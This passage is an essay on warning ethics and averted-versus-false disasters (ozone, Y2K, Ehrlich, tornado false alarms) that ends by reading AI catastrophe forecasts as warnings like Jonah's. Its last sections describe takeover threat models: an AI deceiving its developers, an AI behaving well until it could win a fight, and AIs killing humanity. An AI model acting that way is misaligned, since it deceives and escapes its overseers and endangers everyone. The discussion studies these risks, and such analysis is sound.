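The best argument for overstating a danger is that it may prevent a disaster. In the example of people who act only at a threshold, the inflated forecast of 60 per cent usually did. Listeners may also expect alarmists to exaggerate and discount their warnings, so an accurate figure would leave them with an estimate that is too low. Measured language can fail even when it is accurate. Anders complained to Hannah Arendt, his former wife, that Jaspers's sober writing on the atomic bomb would move nobody.

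Noah does not set a precedent for exaggeration, however. His neighbours cannot believe him when he tells them that they are dead, so he deceives nobody. They know he is performing, and the performance makes a real danger vivid. An inflated probability, by contrast, works only if people mistake it for an honest estimate.

The main objection to inflating a danger is that the warner makes the audience's decision for them. Warners often ask people to give up money or freedom, and people are entitled to weigh such a request against the real evidence. Dupuy acknowledges that the prophet's ruse works better when the audience does not know about it. He prefers a democratic version, in which a group agrees to treat a certain future as fixed and everyone knows that this is a convention. This removes the deception, but also whatever extra fear it would have produced. Defilippi worries that governments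 could use fear and countdowns to sacrifice individual liberties in the name of survival, which he calls "despotic" doomsaying.

Exaggeration also reduces trust, both in the person who exaggerates and in others who give warnings. And it undermines Jonas's advice to give more weight to the worse forecast, which assumes that the forecasts are honest. If every adviser has already inflated the danger, people who follow Jonas give it extra weight a second time and cannot tell which danger is worse.

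Losing people's trust matters even when the feared disaster is human extinction. Trust would be worth nothing if nobody survived, but a warner who needs to exaggerate does not know that the disaster is coming. If it does not come, people will have less reason to believe the next warning, which may be the accurate one. Jaspers's point also applies, since people convinced that the worst is certain may stop trying to prevent it.

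An honest warner can still speak forcefully. Much of the uncertainty about a disaster often concerns what people will do, as in Dupuy's example of global warming. A warner who predicts only what will happen if nobody changes course avoids that uncertainty and can truthfully sound more certain. He can also describe the disaster as vividly as Noah did without overstating its probability. If the evidence is thin even for that conditional prediction, he can argue, as Jonas does, that nobody may gamble with the survival of humanity, even when the danger is unlikely.

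## How to tell an averted disaster from a false alarm

Jonas thought it unjust to mock alarmists when the disaster never comes, because their warnings may have prevented it. An *averted disaster* would have happened if nobody had acted, while a *false alarm* warns of one that would not have happened anyway. The two look alike once the deadline has passed. For example, Nineveh would still have been standing on the forty-first day if Jonah had invented his message.

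In June 2026, forecasters expected huge waves in Wellington, New Zealand, and the city ordered people out of their coastal homes. Hundreds left, the sea did little damage, and commentators asked whether the city had overreacted. *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (Eaves, Dyer and Renwick, 2026) points out that sound precaution can look just like overreaction. Wellington's case is easier to judge than most because evacuating people does not change the waves. The houses that stayed dry show that the flooding was milder than forecast, and a buoy that recorded a wave of about 10 metres shows that the swell was real. When people succeed in stopping the event itself, there is no such evidence to check.

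### What a quiet outcome proves

Suppose the evidence available before a warning gives even odds that the danger is real. Of 200 such warnings, on average 100 will be about real dangers and 100 about imaginary ones. All the imaginary dangers will pass without disaster, but how many of the real ones do will depend on how people respond.

| Response to the warning | Real dangers that pass quietly | Imaginary dangers that pass quietly | Chance that a quiet case was real |
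|---|---|---|---|
| Action that removes a real danger nine times in ten | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Action that removes it half the time | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| No action, and a real danger strikes four times in five | 20 | 100 | 17% |

If people took the most effective action, 90 of the 190 quiet cases were real dangers, so an observer who started at 50% should still put the chance that the danger was real at about 47%. If nobody acted, only 20 of the 120 quiet cases were real dangers, and the chance drops to about 17%.

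In every row of the table, the absence of a disaster lowers the chance that the danger was real, if only slightly, because a real danger sometimes strikes even when people act on the warning, while an imaginary one never does. People who conclude that there was nothing to fear are reasoning as if nobody had acted, but defenders of the warning cannot treat the absence of a disaster as proof that it worked.

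A series of warnings is better evidence than a single one. Suppose a warner is equally likely to be right about every danger or wrong about all of them. He gives ten warnings, and each time people take an action that prevents a real disaster nine times in ten. If he is right, there is only about a 35% chance that all ten disasters will be averted. If he is wrong, none will happen whatever people do. After ten warnings and no disasters, the chance that he is right falls from 50% to about 26%. A long, unbroken record of averted disasters is a reason for suspicion, because at least one would probably have happened if the dangers were real.

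These calculations require estimates of the odds of disaster before anyone acted and the chance that the action would prevent it. People who disagree about a warning usually disagree about both, and they need evidence other than the outcome to estimate them.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, threatened the ozone layer, which filters out ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. The gases drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. Laboratory measurements supported the chemistry. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely each spring. Two years later, instruments on a NASA aircraft flying into the thinned region measured less ozone where there was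 more chlorine monoxide, a product of the reaction.

In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which they phased out ozone-depleting gases. The evidence that the danger was real doesn't depend on what happened afterwards, because scientists had already measured the cause and some of the damage.

Scientists cannot measure how bad ozone loss would have become without the Montreal Protocol, so the atmospheric chemist Paul Newman and his colleagues simulated it. According to NASA, their model combined winds, temperatures, sunlight and chemical reactions. They let emissions of CFCs and similar gases grow by 3% a year, the rate before regulation, and ran the model from 1975 to 2065. Compared with 1980, the simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065.

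*It's official*, a researcher's blog post about the study, notes that the simulation leaves out the effect of the extra CFCs, which are also greenhouse gases, on sea surface temperature. A more important weakness is the assumption that emissions grow by 3% a year until 2065, which could happen only if nobody reacted as the ozone disappeared and skin cancers multiplied. Governments that had refused to act in 1987 would probably have acted later, so the simulation probably overstates the harm the treaty prevented. This objection affects the size of the averted disaster but not the chemistry. The chemists also predicted what the remedy would do, and Newman said in Live Science's *Climate Success Story* that the gases were declining as he and his colleagues had expected.

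### The year-2000 bug

Many programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might mistake the year 2000 for 1900. Engineers could test for this fault by setting a system's clock forward. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, found that American government and business spent about $100 billion on repairs, and the committee judged the expense necessary.

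Hundreds of Y2K faults still appeared in January 2000. Some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, a spy satellite system lost performance and Hong Kong's futures exchange suffered an outage. Engineers fixed most of them quickly, and none caused serious disruption. These failures are good evidence that the bug was real, but they were far less severe than the collapse some people had feared.

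The committee's report contains evidence that part of the alarm was false. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors built into other machines, would fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 lowered the estimate to 0.001%, at least 2,000 times less. These tests largely settled whether this part of the alarm was false before the deadline arrived.

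Y2K, unlike ozone, allows a comparison with other countries. In September 1999 the same committee was particularly concerned about China, Russia, Italy and several oil-producing nations (Los Angeles Times, *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*). Russia's defence ministry had decided for lack of time to skip a certification process in which programmers examined every line of code, according to an American embassy message quoted in Nextgov (1999). All these countries came through with few known problems. Computerworld called the result something of a paradox and quoted a congresswoman who wondered why a snowstorm had just done more damage than the bug.

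The committee offered four explanations:

- Americans had known little about how far other countries depended on computers.
- Countries that started late made more repairs in the last two months than anyone had noticed, using American tools and experience, and many organisations simply turned their clocks back.
- Multinational companies fixed their foreign offices and pushed the host countries to prepare.
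- Many operators switched to manual controls or kept extra staff on duty overnight.

All four explanations came after the event, as did Chisholm's unknown circumstances that made God lenient to Egypt, but outsiders can check them. For example, a clock that somebody has turned back is still wrong a month later. The committee also suspected under-reporting. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, told an international monitoring centre that they had no incidents, though reliable news services had reported many. The committee's chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, said that people abroad were embarrassed and kept quiet, according to Deseret News. That could explain unreported billing errors, but a failed power grid would be hard to hide.

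The fact that Italy and Russia had few problems is therefore strong evidence against the worst forecasts for countries like them. It is weaker evidence about the United States, which had a quarter of the world's computers and more connections between them. American repairs were probably necessary, but perhaps not $100 billion worth. The committee had spent two years urging people to prepare, so it was judging its own advice. Slate found in 2009 that no government, private or academic body had investigated the question since.

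### Ehrlich's famines

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich declared that the battle to feed humanity was over and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, whatever crash programmes governments began. Famines killed many people in Bangladesh and Ethiopia over the next two decades, but not on the scale he predicted. World population has since grown from 3.5 billion to more than 8 billion. HumanProgress (2023), which attacks both Ehrlich and forecasts of AI catastrophe, points out that farm productivity grew even faster.

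Ehrlich could not easily claim to have averted the famines, because he had said it was too late to avert them. Much of the extra food that a defender might credit to his warning came from high-yielding wheat and rice, which plant breeders had begun to develop, out of fear of hunger, before his book appeared. Birth control explains even less, because a child who was not born in 1975 would have eaten little of that decade's food, and the population more than doubled anyway. The growth Ehrlich feared went on for half a century without the famine he expected, which is strong evidence against his theory.

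Acting on a false alarm can also do harm. HumanProgress blames Ehrlich's ideas for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China. It probably overstates his influence, since India had run a national family-planning programme since 1952, but the coercion was real. Anyone who follows Jonas in giving more weight to the worse forecast has to take such harms into account.

According to HumanProgress, Ehrlich still maintained at ninety that he had only got the dates wrong. Stewart Brand, a former supporter, asked how many years must pass without the world ending before people conclude that the reason for predicting its end was wrong.

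### The flood that faith called off

Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that beings from space sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. She announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group under cover, along with paid observers. Several times, the group waited for saucers that did not come. Early on the 21st, Martin wrote down a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood.

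*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reports that the believers accepted this "Christmas message" and began to seek converts, which they had hardly done before. The book presents the change as evidence for what Festinger called cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when facts contradict something they are committed to. On this theory, people may relieve the discomfort by defending the belief harder.

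*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) shows that Festinger's papers, some of which were only recently opened, are evidence against this account. Before the deadline, Martin and her chief followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, had already written to editors, published in magazines, planned a book and pressed their beliefs on teenage visitors. Riecken, whom the group revered as "Brother Henry", mocked Martin's first explanation for the saucers' absence and walked out. When he came back and said his doubts were gone, Martin brightened and wrote the Christmas message. The group soon dissolved. Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and none of the twenty-four volumes of her later teachings describes the flood or its cancellation.

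Kelly adds that scholars who think religious groups usually survive a failed prophecy have mostly studied the survivors, because groups that collapsed are harder to find. The historian Aaron Gulyas, in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, replies that the criticism is narrow, since Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the failure. The two findings are compatible because Martin and the Laugheads gave up the prediction and the excuse for its failure but kept the beliefs that had produced both.

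The Christmas message has the same form as Jonah 3:10, in which God sees what people have done and cancels the disaster. A sceptic in Nineveh on the forty-first day would have had little more evidence that a disaster had been averted than Martin's neighbours had on 22 December. Readers of Jonah have only the narrator's word that God relented. But the Ninevites changed their conduct before the deadline, and their king said beforehand that doing so might save them. Martin's group credited its faith with stopping the flood only after no flood had come. Until then, her messages had promised that believers would escape, and nobody had suggested that they could prevent the flood.

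### Evidence other than the outcome

The best evidence that a warning was sound is a mechanism that other people have confirmed independently, preferably before the deadline. Scientists with no stake in Molina and Rowland's theory could measure chlorine and ozone, but only Martin could read the messages she said came from space. But a confirmed mechanism doesn't establish how large the danger is. The two-digit year was a real fault, yet the first projections for embedded chips were far off.

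Comparison with places that did nothing can help show how large the disaster would have been, if those places faced the same danger and did not benefit from work done elsewhere. Few places meet both conditions. Countries that started their Y2K repairs late used American tools, and all countries share one ozone layer. When a danger threatens the whole world at once, researchers have to use a model instead, and its results are only as reliable as its account of the mechanism and its assumptions about human behaviour.

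Partial harm is informative because precautions seldom work everywhere. The Antarctic ozone hole and the faults of January 2000 are what we would expect if people had averted most of a real danger. Near misses are harder to interpret. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, define a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but, by luck, did not. They argue that hearing about earlier near misses can make people underestimate a risk. In an article on PreventionWeb, Dillon and Tinsley describe a house that escapes a mudslide because trees happen to shield it. The owner may conclude either that mudslides threaten the house or that it is safe from them.

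To choose between these conclusions, the owner has to ask what stopped the mud. The near miss is evidence of danger if the mud stopped by luck, but evidence that the wall works if it was stopped by a wall built for that purpose. McNamara and Dupuy disagree in the same way about why there has been no nuclear war. McNamara thought that luck had prevented one, while Dupuy thinks that the close calls themselves kept people careful.

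People who warn of a disaster can also make their warning easier to judge by saying beforehand when the disaster will come and what would prevent it. Ehrlich named a decade and ruled out a remedy, so readers could see that he was wrong. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970. By the end of 2020 the dates of 48 had passed, and all 48 were wrong. Many of the forecasters had admitted no uncertainty about the date. Rode and Fischbeck also found that scientists mention uncertainty far more often than others do. Forecasts that mention it get less attention online, so the public hears most from the forecasters who are most likely to be proved wrong.

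This record is a good reason to distrust confident dates. It is a poorer guide to whether a catastrophe can happen, because apocalyptic forecasts are, as Rode and Fischbeck put it, "observed only in their failure". If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. Rode and Fischbeck advise scientists to make smaller predictions over shorter periods first, so that people can learn how far to trust them.

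### What a false alarm costs the warner

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy cries "wolf" so often for fun that nobody comes when a wolf appears. Trainor and colleagues (2015) trace research on this "cry-wolf effect" to a 1984 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. Much of the later evidence comes from tornado warnings in the United States, because the National Weather Service records its false alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado.

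About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states and found that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether its residents took shelter. But the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), studied deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004 and found that an increase of one standard deviation in an area's false alarm ratio, a fairly typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12–29%. Deaths are better evidence than survey answers because they reflect what people did in real emergencies. However, areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways that a statistical model misses.

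People's impressions of a warning service may matter more than its record. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a survey of 997 residents of Kyushu in Japan, found no significant link between the actual false alarm ratio where people lived and the ratio they perceived. Those who perceived more false alarms were less likely to evacuate. In the United States, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the weather service less, though their opinions partly reflected local experience. Forecasters can therefore lose credibility over a disaster they helped to avert if people remember it as a false alarm.

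LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015) describes a laboratory experiment in which 354 people decided, over a series of nights, whether to salt a town's roads against ice. They saw a temperature forecast and advice from a computer, and the experiment varied how often the advice proved unnecessary. More false alarms made people less willing to follow it, but the effect was moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. *Socio-meteorology*, a 2021 study of flood warnings, still calls the existence of the cry-wolf effect debatable. It also points out that forecasters' actual thresholds for issuing warnings make sense only if the effect exists, because otherwise they would have no reason to hold back a warning whenever the expected loss exceeded the cost of precautions.

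False alarms seem to do more harm to flat warnings than to probabilistic ones. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* describes an experimental game in which people protected themselves more often when they heard a probability than when they heard unqualified advice. The false certainty of the advice made it more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect, and giving both together captured most of the benefits of each. This result counts against Dupuy's view that people ignore a disaster they regard as merely possible, but the game had small stakes and many rounds, so it does not refute him on nuclear war.

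*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that compliance with volcano alerts likewise suffers most when people take them as yes-or-no predictions. It also compares false alarms with failures to evacuate. In 1976, officials evacuated people from around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière, and later reviewers judged the evacuation justified even though the feared eruption never came. The failure to evacuate people near Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia before its deadly 1985 eruption has drawn criticism ever since.

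A single false alarm seems to do little to make people ignore later warnings. On 26 October 2024 Israel's earthquake warning system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026), in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, surveyed 1,043 people soon afterwards and found that most were still willing to follow such alerts, though they tolerated false earthquake alerts less than false missile alerts. The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) likewise advises that one false alarm does not usually reduce later response if officials explain it, but that repeated ones can. In Carnation, a Washington State town below a dam, the siren has sounded falsely many times. One resident told Nautilus that next time she would wait to find out whether the danger was real, although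 she knew that waiting was probably wrong.

These findings may understate the problem for someone who warns of a preventable disaster. Taking shelter does not stop a tornado, so a weather service can point to the tornadoes it predicted correctly. If people prevent every disaster he warns of, he has no correct predictions to point to, and all his warnings can look like false alarms. Eaves and colleagues recommend public reviews after each emergency, like those California requires, of what officials knew, what they decided and how well their actions worked. For the year-2000 bug, such a review could have compared the faults engineers found in testing with the failures in countries that had tested little, while the records were still recent.

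## AI catastrophe forecasts read as warnings to Nineveh

An AI catastrophe forecast is a claim that advanced AI will, or probably will, kill or permanently disempower humanity, usually assuming that present development continues. The people who make these forecasts have not correctly predicted any earlier catastrophe of this kind. The best-known forecasters are Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. In 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "it" in the title is superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best humans at almost every kind of thinking.

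### Religious writers on AI, with and without Jonah

Few writers have compared these forecasts with Jonah's. *The Grim Satisfaction of AI Doomsaying* (Johnson, 2026) comes closest. Johnson, who helps run a religious studies programme at the University of Chicago, remarks that religious predictions of the end and AI doomsaying both tend to contain an "if" clause. Some believers expect God to spare them if they are faithful, and some AI researchers expect humanity to survive if they solve the alignment problem of making AI systems behave as people intend.

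Johnson mentions Jonah once, to criticize the forecasters. In the text that Religion News Service reprinted, he grants that one of the book's authors may be a "prophet of doom", but adds that, as with Jonah, predicting people's destruction only makes them more devoted. He means devoted to AI, because a technology that could end the world sounds powerful and worth investing in. The comparison fits Nineveh badly. The Ninevites became devoted to the God who threatened them, and that devotion made them give up the conduct he condemned. For AI developers, building AI is both the conduct and the danger, so becoming more devoted to AI leads them to build more of it.

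*GodBots*, a study sheet on the Jewish text library Sefaria, also connects Jonah with AI but leaves out his warning. It places the plant and the worm from chapter 4 alongside an artificial man from the Talmud and the computer worm that a graduate student released in 1988, which crashed much of the early internet. It asks whether the engineer or the user is responsible for what an AI does, as an ox's owner may be when it gores someone. The sheet ends with Gersonides, a medieval French philosopher who held that God knows people's free choices only as possibilities. That passage would bear directly on Nineveh, but the sheet does not connect the two. Richard Block's Yom Kippur talk, on the Times of Israel's blogs, also discusses AI alongside Jonah and draws a lesson about empathy.

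Other Jewish responses to the dangers of AI draw on different sources. In April 2026 the Brooklyn rabbi Joseph Potasnik quoted Moses' farewell speech in Deuteronomy to religious leaders and representatives of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026). VINnews' *The Netziv's Warning About ChatGPT and AI's Future* (2026) draws on a nineteenth-century rabbi's reading of the Tower of Babel, and on the tradition that Jacob prepared to meet his brother Esau by sending gifts, praying and getting ready for battle. Jacob may be a better model than the king of Nineveh, because he was preparing to face an adversary rather than a judge. Hollander (2026), in *Jews are having the wrong conversation about artificial intelligence*, appeals to the Jewish record of activism on civil rights and the climate,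 and urges Jews to campaign for AI safety as well.

Some Christian writers offer reassurance. The Christian Post's *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (2026) says that Jesus will have it. Wells, in *Is AI the end of the world?*, written for the British Christian charity CARE, argues that the world will end only when God decides, so Christians need not fear an AI apocalypse. He still wants guardrails, because sinful people build and use the technology. He treats the forecasts as predictions of the end of the world that compete with the book of Revelation. But a catastrophe can be terrible without ending history, as the fall of Jerusalem was, so belief in a promised end is no assurance that an AI catastrophe won't happen.

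Ruby Thelot, in an essay for the Social Science Research Council, also reads AI doom as an end-times story. Such a story starts with discontent and a prophecy that calls people to act, followed by a time of suffering and then a point where humanity's survival is at stake. Thelot calls this last stage the prophecy's validation. Jonah's story never reaches that stage, and forecasters who campaign to stop an AI disaster are trying to prevent it too. A Muslim preacher could use the Qur'an's account of the people of Yunus equally well, since they believed in time.

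### The wording of the forecasts

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a conditional sentence. The book's fuller statement, quoted in Human Progress' *The AI Debate*, applies to any group, anywhere, that builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". The claim would not be refuted if nobody ever built one. In form it resembles Jeremiah's offer to Zedekiah more than Jonah's five words, because Yudkowsky and Soares state the condition and recommend a way to avoid meeting it. They want every country to ban companies from continuing to develop AI as they have been, and MIRI has published a draft treaty.

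In MIRI's *Are you just pessimistic?*, Yudkowsky and Soares also write that humanity can "hit the brakes" and, with a lot more time, might put itself in a position to build superintelligence safely. However, they don't qualify their prediction of deaths with "probably". A sympathetic reviewer, in *Book Review*, adds the word and still concludes that building superintelligence under present conditions would be highly unwise. The qualification barely weakens the argument, since probable extinction is reason enough not to build, and it gives critics less to attack.

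Yudkowsky has not always stated the condition. HumanProgress, which compared him with Paul Ehrlich in 2023, quotes him as saying that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, and that he saw basically no hopeful outcomes consistent with his model. These remarks combine two beliefs, that superintelligence would kill everyone and that people will probably build it soon. Someone who hears only the combined forecast may take him for a fatalist, as HumanProgress does when it tells its readers that on his view they can only wait for death. Yet the same article reports that he wants governments to track sales of the chips used to train AI and to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike, which a fatalist would have no reason to propose.

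El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, also drops the condition, writing that the book and *AI 2027*, another 2025 publication, assert that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. But the book's title gives no date, and *AI 2027* has two endings. In that scenario, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, an American company discovers that its most advanced AI is deceiving it. In one ending the company races on and the AIs eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other it slows down and people survive, though a small group holds enormous power. Wells quotes the scenario's unqualified statement that superintelligent AIs "will dictate humanity's future", which sounds much more like Jonah than the two endings do.

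*AI 2027* gave dates that its forecasters have since moved back. Kokotajlo wrote in November 2025 that progress had been somewhat slower than in the story, that he had thought 2027 a little early even when he published it, and that he now said "around 2030" with much uncertainty. A new version of the group's model, released that December, put the full automation of programming about three years later than the old one had. The forecasters had changed their estimate of how fast the work was going. Nobody had slowed down in response to the warning, as Nineveh repented in response to Jonah's. Changing the estimate before the date arrived, and giving reasons, is better practice than Ehrlich's claim decades later that he had only got the dates wrong, though a forecaster who could always move the date would never have to give up the forecast.

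Stated probabilities of doom are often harder to interpret than the book's title. Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* reports that in early September 2026 a leading researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Wells mentions an estimate of around 10% over thirty years. Neither figure, as reported, comes with an assumption about whether people will respond to the warning.

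| | Chance of catastrophe if nobody responds | Chance of catastrophe if people respond | Chance that people respond | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 50% | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Second forecaster | 10% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| First forecaster, after the public relaxes | 50% | 0% | 50% | 25% |

The first forecaster thinks everything depends on what people do, while the second thinks nothing they do will help. A government that hears "10%" from both cannot tell that only one of them is giving it a reason to act. The first forecaster's figure can also be self-defeating. If people find 10% reassuring and the chance that they respond falls to 50%, the danger rises to 25%. He would do better to publish the risk if people do not respond, 50%, and the risk if they do, 0%, as Venn's advice on conditional statements implies.

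Forecasters often say they hope to be wrong, which can mean hoping that the disaster is averted or hoping that the forecast itself is false. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that nobody will build a superintelligence with present methods. Their claim would be wrong only if somebody built one and humanity survived, so if nobody does, people will never find out whether it was true. By contrast, Sojourners' *Prophets Don't Tweet 'I Told You So'* describes Jonah finding a spot outside the walls with a good view after delivering his message. A warner who wants to see his forecast come true has little reason to explain how to avoid the disaster, and Jonah did not mention a way.

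### The warner and the deadline

The Ninevites believed Jonah at once, and the narrator and the reader know that God had sent him, but AI forecasters have to earn belief. Some have scientific standing, such as Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped invent the methods behind modern AI and whom an Associated Press story on TribLive likens to a modern-day prophet. Others run the companies building the systems. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". He and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both addressed the United Nations Security Council in September 2026, and Hollander reports that Amodei described how people could lose control of advanced models.

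People distrust the heads of AI companies, and the evangelical writer Russell Moore thinks this distrust has misled them. Moore (2026), in *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, asks why nobody cares that the heads of the most influential AI companies agree that their systems are almost beyond human control. The book of Jonah supports him on one point, since its prophet is sulky and disobedient but his message still comes from God. But a company head has an interest in making his product sound powerful, and the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, whom Johnson quotes, think some of the warnings are sales talk. A researcher who gives up his job is harder to dismiss on these grounds. The Yeshiva World's *Former OpenAI And Anthropic Researcher Says AI Could “Kill Us All”* reports that Jacob Cookson resigned from Anthropic and warned of a race to superhuman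 AI without adequate safeguards. His resignation is good evidence that he is sincere, but he could still be mistaken.

Forecasters can also earn trust by predicting smaller things first, much as Chisholm thought Deuteronomy's test worked for short-range prophecies. A contributor to *The AI people have been right a lot*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, once thought that AI was a "nothingburger" and that a forecast of human-level AI by 2047 was absurdly early. He now thinks the AI safety community was right about the pace of progress, and if anything too cautious, but that whether it is right about the risk is a separate question. It is sensible to separate the two, since Ehrlich was right that the population would keep growing but wrong about what would follow.

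Jonah gave Nineveh forty days, so its people knew when to act and when the danger had passed. AI forecasters give different dates or none. Cookson names 2030, while Yudkowsky and Soares make their warning conditional on an event instead of a date. In *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K* (Bryan 2026), a blogger complains that AI risk is perpetually "five years away", whereas anyone could circle 1 January 2000 on a calendar. Nineveh could stop fasting on the forty-first day, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the danger will last as long as anybody is able to build a superintelligence unsafely. Micah's threat, on Chisholm's reading, was similar because it came back when people returned to their old ways. Governments would have to keep up a ban for decades as memory of the original alarm faded.

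### The remedy and the ruler

The king of Nineveh knew what reform was, though not whether it would save his city. AI forecasters disagree about what reform would be. Yudkowsky and Soares ask people to stop building advanced AI, while many researchers want to make it safe as they build it. Stopping requires nearly everyone's cooperation but no new science, whereas making AI safe requires a scientific solution that nobody yet has. Bryan observes that programmers facing the year-2000 bug only had to find the date fields, expand them and test the result, while alignment has no such known repair.

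Johnson argues that because the "if" clause in many forecasts concerns alignment, fear persuades enthusiasts to spend even more on building AI properly instead of making them reluctant to build it. In the Mishnah's terms, they may be offering fasting where the warning called for deeds. A developer could reply that safety research is the deed, and he would be right if alignment can keep up with the systems he is making, but if it can't, his research spending won't change what the finished system does.

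Nineveh also had a king whose decree bound every person and animal. No ruler today has such power over AI. TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* describes an open letter in which two ministers asked President Trump to approach AI with wisdom, a religious appeal that comes close to the scene in Jonah. But Trump has described AI as a race with China, and even if he followed the letter, he could not command a Chinese laboratory. Rivalry makes each side afraid to stop first. Companies have the same problem, because one that pauses loses customers and staff to its competitors.

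A ruler may even push a careful company away from restraint. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026), the American government declared Anthropic a threat to the supply chain in February 2026 and banned it from government contracts after the company refused to let the government use its product for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. Refusing those uses is not the same as halting work on superintelligence, but the case shows that a company can be severely punished for restraint.

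If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the present case is also stricter than Nineveh's, because one builder anywhere is enough to cause the catastrophe. God judged the city as a whole, and one household that went on stealing would presumably not have doomed it. If ten developers could build a superintelligence, and each independently had a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would hold back is only about 35%. This is the best argument for enforcing a ban instead of relying on conscience. Enforcement is less hopeless than universal repentance, because few organisations can afford the chips, and a small number of governments could watch most of them. Yudkowsky's proposal to track chips depends on this.

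### A danger that cannot relent

God could choose to spare Nineveh, as he chose to postpone Ahab's sentence and to give Hezekiah fifteen more years after he wept. But regret would not make a faulty technical system safe, and a mistake in its design could cause harm even if its developers meant well. Pleading would not stop a chemical reaction, nor would it stop an AI whose goals exclude human welfare.

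The difference also works in humanity's favour. The king of Nineveh had to ask "Who knows?" because even complete reform gave him no claim on God. If people do not build a dangerous machine, it cannot hurt them, and they need nobody's forgiveness. The prophets' moral language can therefore mislead by suggesting that an AI catastrophe would be a punishment for greed or pride. A humble laboratory would face the same result as an arrogant one that made the same error.

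The main dispute is whether the danger allows second chances in a more ordinary sense. Engineers usually make a technology safer by using it, finding faults and correcting them. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will fail for superintelligence because of a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to resist correction, and "after", when an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed. In their view, safety methods developed before the gap must work the first time they are used after it.

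In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that AIs will pass through many stages between powerlessness and the ability to take over, rather than crossing a sharp gap. The three founded Mechanize, and they say critics accuse the company of work that will destroy the world. Their example of an intermediate stage is Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not wipe out humanity. They argue that people can notice and correct problems at such stages, as OpenAI did while its models became far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

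Yudkowsky and Soares answer an objection of this kind with a story about captive dragons that will roast their keepers once grown, whether they grow quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons do not exist, so nobody can learn from them how much a slow upbringing helps. The story is weak evidence, but it illustrates why a gradual transition would not guarantee safety. Developers can correct only faults that appear while people can still survive them, and an AI that understood it would lose a fight might behave well until it could win. Barnett and colleagues have good evidence that developers can correct visible faults, but the disagreement is about faults that would stay hidden.

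### Successful failures and unfalsifiable stories

Suppose governments believed Yudkowsky and Soares and enforced a ban on building superintelligence, and everyone was still alive fifty years later. Defenders of the book could call this a success, as Jonas would, but everyone would also have survived without the ban if the warning had been a false alarm. Nobody could check by comparing the outcome with a world in which people had built a superintelligence. So the case for the warning has to rest on what people can learn about AI before anyone builds a superintelligence.

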